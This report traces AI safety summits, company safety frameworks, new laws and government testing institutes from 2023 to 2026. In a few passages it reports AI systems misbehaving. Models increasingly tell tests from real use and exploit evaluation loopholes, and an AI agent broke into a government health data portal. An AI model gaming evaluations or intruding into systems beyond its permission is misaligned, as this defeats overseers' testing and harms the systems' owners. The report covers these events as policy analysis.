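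Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. It also includes a reply from Mistral, which received a failing grade overall and argues that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights. This may be a fair criticism of some grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the document it promised.

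These results are not unusual for voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises made to the US government from 2023 onward and found an average of 52%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The forum's members may score higher because they learn from one another, or because companies that already cared more were more likely to join. These percentages aren't comparable with SaferAI's because the two teams used different standards.

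### Following the promise to stop into Anthropic's framework

Anthropic is a favorable case because it published the first such framework, in September 2023, and has led most of the rankings since. Until early 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment close to the fourth step at Seoul, that the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

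Even then, Anthropic reserved the right, in a footnote, to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. It argued mainly that one company's pause would do little good if its competitors carried on, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It also argued that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

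The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold is a model that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. For such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further, with security that would probably have to match a RAND standard meant to stop state-backed thieves from stealing the weights. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

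So Anthropic could follow its policy and still release a model that crosses this threshold with less protection than it thinks the industry needs. That is hard to reconcile with the promise at Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the threshold. But the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did so at length.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were critical at first but ended up mildly favorable. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their view is reasonable as a judgment of Anthropic, but it is bad news for the summits because it suggests that the most demanding sentence in the Seoul text was never going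 to hold for a company acting alone.

Outsiders can check much of this. They can compare the policy's dated versions to see what was removed, read the thresholds, and see whether Anthropic publishes the regular risk reports it now promises. The public documents don't show whether the tests revealed everything a model can do, whether the safeguards work as described, or what was redacted. The policy provides for some outside review, but Williams and Freund conclude that the new measures still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

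One remedy is an audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests translating each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can test, as financial auditors do. For instance, a promise to protect model weights might become a rule about which employees have access and a log the reviewer can inspect. Without that step, two reviewers could draw opposite conclusions from the same vague sentence.

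### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, five days before Anthropic dropped its pledge, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a new set of company promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

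Companies made two commitments, the first of which is to help governments understand how people use AI. Vaishnaw said this would involve anonymized, aggregated information to inform policy on jobs and skills, according to Daily Excelsior. The second concerns evaluations in different languages and cultural settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. A model that does well on tests in English may do poorly for a farmer asking about a crop disease in Marathi, and its developer won't discover this by testing only in English.

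Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which uses the term loosely. At New Delhi the companies agreed to share information and test more widely, which is useful to a country like India. Better testing in neglected languages could well uncover safety problems, since a model's safeguards might fail in a language its developers rarely test. But the companies did not promise to set a danger threshold or hold a model back, so they committed to much less than they had at Seoul, where they accepted, at least on paper, a limit on what they would release.

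The New Delhi commitments do not replace those from Seoul, and the five global companies named above have signed both. But the leading American developers were at the summit, and India could have asked them about the missing frameworks and the weakened pledges. It chose a different subject for its company commitments.

### From promise to law

The law now requires some companies to have a framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as one.

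New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Unlike the summit commitments, the European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the risk tiers in those frameworks must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. That is more exact than the Seoul text, which says only that it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

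| Rule | Who has to have a framework | Who receives it | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | The public | None |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The public | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The public | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

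Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reporting duties go beyond at least one company's own rules. OpenAI said in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

The EU code may also have influenced Mistral when the Seoul promise did not. Mistral has published no framework, but it has signed the code, so it is supposed to give one to the AI Office. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, Meta declined to sign, and Z.ai has taken no public position.

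The laws share a weakness with the Seoul commitments: the company still writes the framework, so a developer that promises less has less to violate. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than an earlier version of its voluntary policy. The policy that people argue about may therefore not be the one a regulator would enforce. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits would start to answer the questions that public documents leave open.

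### How much credit the summits deserve

The idea of a safety framework predates the summits. METR introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it about six weeks before the Bletchley summit. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, and don't mention the summits.

The Seoul summit spread the practice to more companies. METR's August 2024 study covered three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later, just after the deadline, it covered twelve, including companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the nine added companies would probably have published anyway, and Magic signed only days before the Paris summit. But Naver, G42 and Cohere were under much less public pressure than OpenAI, and they most likely published when they did because they had accepted a deadline in front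 of governments.

This probably also made the legislators' work easier. By the time California passed its law, most of the big American developers already had a framework, and it is harder for a company to call a requirement impossible after promising to meet it voluntarily. There is no way to know whether the laws would have passed without Seoul. The summits seem to deserve a good share of the credit for the number of frameworks, less for the laws, and little for the frameworks' quality.

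The laws are harder to undo than the summit commitments. A new administration in Washington can decline to sign a summit declaration, as the United States did in Paris, but it can't repeal SB 53 on its own. California's legislature would have to change the law, Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to strike it down. The EU's rules also cover American companies that offer their models in Europe, whoever is president. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to drop its pledge to pause by its own decision, and did so less than two years after Seoul.

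## The scientific report and the network of AI safety institutes

Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess their own models. Governments started two projects to gather their own evidence: a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which they commissioned at Bletchley, and a network of government testing institutes, which leaders proposed at Seoul. Both continue between summits, whoever is hosting. But most of the leading models come from American companies, and in 2026 the US government kept its name off the report and asked two of those companies to withhold new models from British testers.

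### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, under which Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. Every country that attended the Bletchley summit could nominate one person to an advisory panel, on which the EU, the OECD and the United Nations also have seats.

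Panel members comment on drafts and meet at least twice while the writers prepare an edition. If they can't agree, the chair decides, so a government's nominee can't block a finding. A member who still disagrees with the near-final text can have that view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* compares the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The comparison is limited because governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line. Bengio's writers don't need that approval, which makes them faster and more independent, but it also means no government has committed itself to what they write. The report makes no policy recommendations.

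The second edition kept much the same process. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, companies, civil society organizations and a group of senior researchers commented on a combined draft. Staff from the British institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

### What the 2025 and 2026 editions found

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 and drew on 96 experts. It covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as frontier risks. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to frontier risks, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel.

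| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI could do cyber tasks of low and medium complexity, and state-sponsored groups were exploring its use | Criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
| Biological and chemical weapons | In some tests an AI system planned the production of biological weapons better than experts with internet access; one company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices build such weapons |
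| Loss of control | Current systems weren't capable of it, and experts disagreed widely about the next several years | Current systems still weren't capable of it, but they had improved in relevant areas such as working autonomously |

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them and still be dangerous. Government institutes rely mainly on such tests, so their results, like those of the companies, are weaker evidence that a model is safe.

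Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may act too late. An annual report can only partly help, because the models change faster than the report does. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A reader of the February report probably wouldn't have expected such a serious event within months, though it doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear path back to human control.

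### The United States leaves the panel

As reported, the United States did not back the 2026 edition, and the published lists of panel members help to show when it withdrew. The US Department of Commerce had a place on the panel for the interim version of May 2024 and nominated one of its officials, Saif Khan, for the first full edition. The Trump administration did not give up the seat immediately, and in July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still listed an American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an interim update published that November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still reported 30 countries on the panel.

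The edition of February 2026 names 29. Every country from the 2025 list is there except the United States.

Bengio confirmed at the time that the US had declined to back the report, and said American officials had commented on earlier versions. The Commerce Department gave no reason. It may have objected to something in the text, but the administration was also leaving other international bodies that winter, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's content.

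The practical loss was small. The panel only gives technical feedback, and a disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the British government expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, so the report lost its official advocate in Washington, while China kept its seat on the panel.

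The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a political text that doesn't mention risk, in the same month that it did not put its name to the scientific report, which is almost entirely about risk.

### From two institutes to a network

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is the best-funded body of its kind. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, and it spends about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news report *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* (reporter.gr).

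The American institute came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, formally established it in February 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Two months later the American and British governments agreed to develop tests together. In August OpenAI and Anthropic signed legally non-binding agreements to let the US institute examine their models before and after release.

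The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began on 21 November 2024 in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

By mid-2025 members had run three joint testing exercises. In the first, just before the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it made things up when answering questions about a given text. They mainly wanted to find out how consistently different teams could run the same test. The second exercise tested the safeguards of two other models in ten languages. Their effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm, and people still had to check the grades that AI systems gave the answers. The third exercise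 tested AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and most of the lessons were again about method.

These results are modest, but the teams used models that were already public, so no member had to ask a company or a government for early access. That advantage looks more important now than it did at the time.

Elizabeth Kelly, who led both the network and the US institute, resigned after President Trump took office, and the network's chair stayed empty until members elected Oliver Ilott, the director of the British institute, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI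 measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

When the network was renamed, its purpose narrowed from advancing AI safety to measuring and evaluating AI systems. The British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of development. The change probably also made the network more comfortable for Washington, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. All ten members stayed, including the United States, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Better measurement is useful to any government, but it doesn't determine what level of risk is unacceptable, which the Seoul ministers had wanted to decide together.

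### How the US institute became CAISI

The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware, the institute's work hardly changed, and it still tests frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

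The US institute also kept working with its British counterpart. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes access to their models, training data and classifiers (the filters that catch dangerous requests). Testers with that access can learn much more than ordinary customers because they can see why a safeguard failed.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force after renegotiation. The new agreements raised the number of participating companies from two to five under an administration that had renamed the institute to distance itself from the previous administration.

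CAISI's position inside the government was less secure. Chris Fall, its director that May, had replaced Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whom the administration pushed out four days into the job. A month later, President Trump gave other agencies the leading role in early access.

### Thirty days of early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Officials use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory license or clearance. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that the government gets access before any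 other "trusted partner".

The lead agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues add that the order doesn't directly mention testing, and that it's unclear whether the 30 days will feed into CAISI's evaluations or run in parallel with them. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order handed CAISI's existing work to a new group, and that CAISI's ability to publish its findings was in doubt.

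Foreign governments can't easily plan around these arrangements. In August the White House finished a framework for the reviews and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allies have no public document to consult about when their own testers will get access. The reviews apply only to closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

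Accounts still differ on how voluntary the system is. In late June, before the framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 first to a handful of organizations the White House had approved, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Later that summer, CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would need government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

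The official may be legally right, but a company that declines a voluntary request has to consider what else the government could do to it, and by then the government had already acted against Anthropic.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, in the second week of June. About three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and a more restricted model, Mythos 5. The department cited national security, and there was also a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

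The ban applied to allies as well as rivals. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to The Next Web. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the ban made it harder to find and fix software flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only slightly ahead of others, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, which anyone could still use.

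The administration restored access after weeks of negotiation, once Anthropic agreed to add guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities. The short suspension had a lasting effect on allies' expectations. In July many of the governments in Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize.

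### The September request to hold models back from British testers

The British institute had more to lose than most customers, because companies had routinely let it test models before release. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of an early version of Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to the model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

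On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, who said that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore well established, though neither the White House nor the companies had commented publicly.

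The official described American testers going first and partners afterward, though some of the coverage made this sound like a permanent ban. If American testers had already finished with GPT-6 Astra, this order would also explain how the British could have tested it under a policy that supposedly applied to every new model.

AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, so the US government understandably wanted to protect American systems before passing a powerful new model to anyone else. But getting access after the Americans may be worth very little to the British. If American officials use their full 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, the British institute can test it like any other customer, but it has lost the chance to find a flaw while the developer can still delay the release.

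The White House backed down within three weeks. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a report in The Telegraph that the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

That example doesn't prove access is fully restored, because the September request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan didn't name all the models or say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked about access, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

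### How well technical cooperation has lasted

Technical cooperation may have outlasted political cooperation. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 but was still in the institutes' network that December. Its own institute was renamed but survived the change of administration, and now has agreements with more companies than it did under Biden. Officials in both administrations wanted to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and they needed specialists to find out.

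But most of that work is domestic and can be done without sharing anything with other countries, and the international side of American participation has shrunk. The United States gave up the chair of the network and its seat on the report's panel. It also asked companies to put it ahead of its closest testing partner in the queue. In February 2026 it joined the political text but not the scientific one, the reverse of the supposed pattern. American testing has lasted well, but the willingness to share it has varied from month to month.

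Technical cooperation is also vulnerable because access to models has to be renewed with each release, which gives Washington a new chance to refuse every few weeks. A government endorses a declaration only once, and its name normally stays on the list. Washington can also refuse access without announcing it. The British institute went without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks before Politico reported the White House's request.

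Britain still has bargaining power because companies want good testers and the British institute has some of the best. The reversal in October also suggests that Washington can be persuaded. But the institute relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and the US government can pressure those companies. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy center at Cambridge, argued that the voluntary approach would be hard to defend to the British public if leading companies stopped cooperating, according to the Armenian site mitk.am.

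A British law could require companies to submit models to the institute for testing before selling them in Britain, but it probably wouldn't cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organizations. Foreign testers need the US government's consent to test models of that kind. Without that consent, they can still download open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and test them for as long as they like.

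## What the United States did at each summit, 2023 to 2026

American officials attended all four summits and endorsed the declarations at three. They did not endorse the one in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office. The change of president doesn't fully explain the record, because his administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, one day after the head of its delegation told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

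### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley on 2 November, as her press secretary had announced a week earlier (Allen, 2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also spoke at the summit.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit opened, so US officials arrived with a finished policy. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) explained that under the order, the Commerce Department would ask developers of frontier models what they had done about safety, cybersecurity and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

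Raimondo also announced that the United States would create its own AI safety institute and promised that it would formally partner with Britain's. She recalled that the superpowers had cooperated on global safeguards in the nuclear age, and said her government was working toward "ultimately policy alignment across the globe" on advanced AI. That goal was more ambitious than the Bletchley Declaration, which left each country to write policies that suited its own circumstances.

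Harris gave her main speech the day before, at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. But she suggested that it is also "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

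This was a polite disagreement with the hosts, who had left bias and misinformation to other international bodies. Harris kept pressing the point at Bletchley, where she told journalists that part of the American role had been to require "some understanding and appreciation for the full spectrum of risks" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*). She had also made it a priority to give civil society groups an equal voice.

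The declaration mentions bias, privacy and disinformation. Other governments also wanted a wider agenda, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to Harris. Still, some of the pressure to move the series beyond frontier AI came from the United States, well before France or India hosted a summit.

Harris presented American domestic policy as a model for other countries, because AI built in one country affects people everywhere. She wanted governments to apply existing international rules to AI and write new ones. She called the voluntary commitments that American companies had made to the White House a first step, and said she and Biden would work with Congress on legislation.

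Vice President Harris's office timed several other announcements for the trip. Thirty-one countries had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The administration also asked all nations to support standards that would let people check whether a government document or video is authentic.

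The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, it joined a smaller group of governments that backed a plan for safety testing. According to the UK government, they recognized their growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to share the results with other countries where people would use the models, if they could do so safely.

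Since most of the leading developers are American, much of this work would fall to the US government. The plan covered test results but did not promise anyone access to the models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. This request did not strictly contradict what the United States had supported at Bletchley, but it was far from the spirit of it.

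### Seoul, May 2024

Harris represented the United States again, according to The Washington Times (2024), this time by video at the virtual leaders' session on 21 May. BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024) includes a photograph of President Yoon Suk Yeol in Seoul listening to her speak. Ministers met in person the next day. The UK government's official participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names only governments and organizations, so it doesn't show who led the US delegation at that meeting.

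At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the United States endorsed both main texts, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* and the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. By endorsing the Ministerial Statement, it accepted the plan for risk thresholds.

The larger US contribution was technical. As the summit opened, Raimondo released a strategy for the US institute and announced that it would help launch a global network of similar bodies that would meet near San Francisco later that year, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The institute would test advanced models, write evaluation guidelines, and work on the lack of standard measurements for frontier AI.

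Raimondo also gave a political reason for the network. She wanted the rules on AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". The remark was very likely aimed at China, though she didn't name it.

By then Raimondo had kept her promise to the British. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she described the memorandum between the two institutes that she and Michelle Donelan had signed as the culmination of her commitment at Bletchley. This is one of the few cases in the series where an American official made a specific promise at a summit and then publicly reported keeping it.

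Trump won the presidential election two weeks before the network's first meeting, so the Biden administration launched the network knowing that the Trump administration would decide whether the United States stayed in it.

### The end of Biden's AI order, January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the reporting duty that Harris and Raimondo had presented to other governments less than fifteen months earlier.

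Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. Officials had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The president's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

Neither step changed what the United States had endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul, and the country is still on both lists. The US AI safety institute also survived. But the main domestic measure that American officials had cited at Bletchley was an executive order, so one signature was enough to revoke it.

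### Paris, February 2025

Vice President JD Vance led the delegation to Paris, where he gave his first foreign address. The speech built on Trump's executive actions from the previous month, according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025). Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

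He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's gold standard, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- The administration would favor uses of AI that help workers.

Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that winning in AI would depend on power plants and chip factories. He also argued that when a dominant company calls for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

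That is a fair question, since a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a startup. It applies less well to the commitments governments and companies had made at Seoul, which concern severe risks from the most capable models, because few startups can afford to build such models.

Vance criticized Europe most sharply, objecting to the European Union's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. According to CSIS, Vance did not stay to hear the next speaker, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

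But Vance did not reject international cooperation, or even international rules. He said America wanted to partner with everyone in the room and that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI and not strangle it. He invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. Harris had also offered American policy as a model, though her policy was the opposite of his.

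Vance also shared Raimondo's concern about authoritarian governments, and expressed it much more bluntly. He warned that some had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. He said the United States would work with allies to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". The danger he discussed was mostly that of hostile states having powerful AI.

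The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement, and neither immediately explained why, according to Deccan Herald's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The French presidency said other countries might still join in the hours after the summit, but the United States did not. It reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS.

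None of these reported objections concerns frontier risk, which France had almost entirely left out. CSIS also notes that Vance and President Macron agreed on playing down risks and emphasizing opportunity and investment. So the United States rejected a text that had already moved toward its new position on safety.

The only risk that governments named in the Paris statement was to information integrity, an issue that shows how far American policy had shifted. At Bletchley, Harris had called misinformation and disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. In Paris, Vance complained about rules for "policing so-called misinformation". The Biden administration would probably have found much of the Paris text easy to support, perhaps easier than Britain's narrow original agenda.

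### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered, on 23 July 2025. Its third part, on diplomacy and security, is the fullest account of what the administration wanted from other countries between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

The first aim was to export American AI to allies and partners so that they would not turn to China. The Commerce Department would put together packages of chips, models, software and applications for them. The second aim was to tighten export controls. The government would enforce its restrictions on advanced chips more strictly, close gaps in those on chipmaking equipment, and press allies to adopt matching rules. It could penalize allies that undercut the American controls.

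The plan also says that too many efforts in international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. Harris had cited one such code, agreed by the G7, as an achievement when she spoke to reporters at Bletchley.

America's AI Action Plan recommended that the State and Commerce Departments use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to push for approaches to AI governance that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A government following that advice would still attend summits, and could endorse a text if it accepted the wording.

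The same part of the plan kept some of the concerns from the Bletchley summit. It assigned CAISI to work with other agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it included measures to make it harder to order the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. The administration wanted to do this testing in the United States and did not propose common limits with other governments.

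### New Delhi, February 2026

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the India AI Impact Summit. It was the first time a vice president did not represent the United States. Jacob Helberg of the State Department, William Kimmitt of the Commerce Department and Ambassador Sergio Gor joined Kratsios, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

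In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) continued Vance's argument. He welcomed the series' shift from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic". He said too many international forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still maintained an atmosphere of fear.

Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and that the administration had said this many times. He argued that AI policy should be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Vance had made the same point about established companies, but his language was more accommodating and left room for international regulation of the right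 kind.

He favored rules for particular sectors and uses of AI, and said the administration was working with legislators on a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and workers. He also thought people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that earning their trust required policies that protect the public interest.

Most of the speech was an offer to sell. Kratsios told governments that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best available technology now, while their own companies develop alternatives. To help them buy it from the United States, he announced several programs:

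- The National Champions Initiative would include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages.
- Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for the technology.
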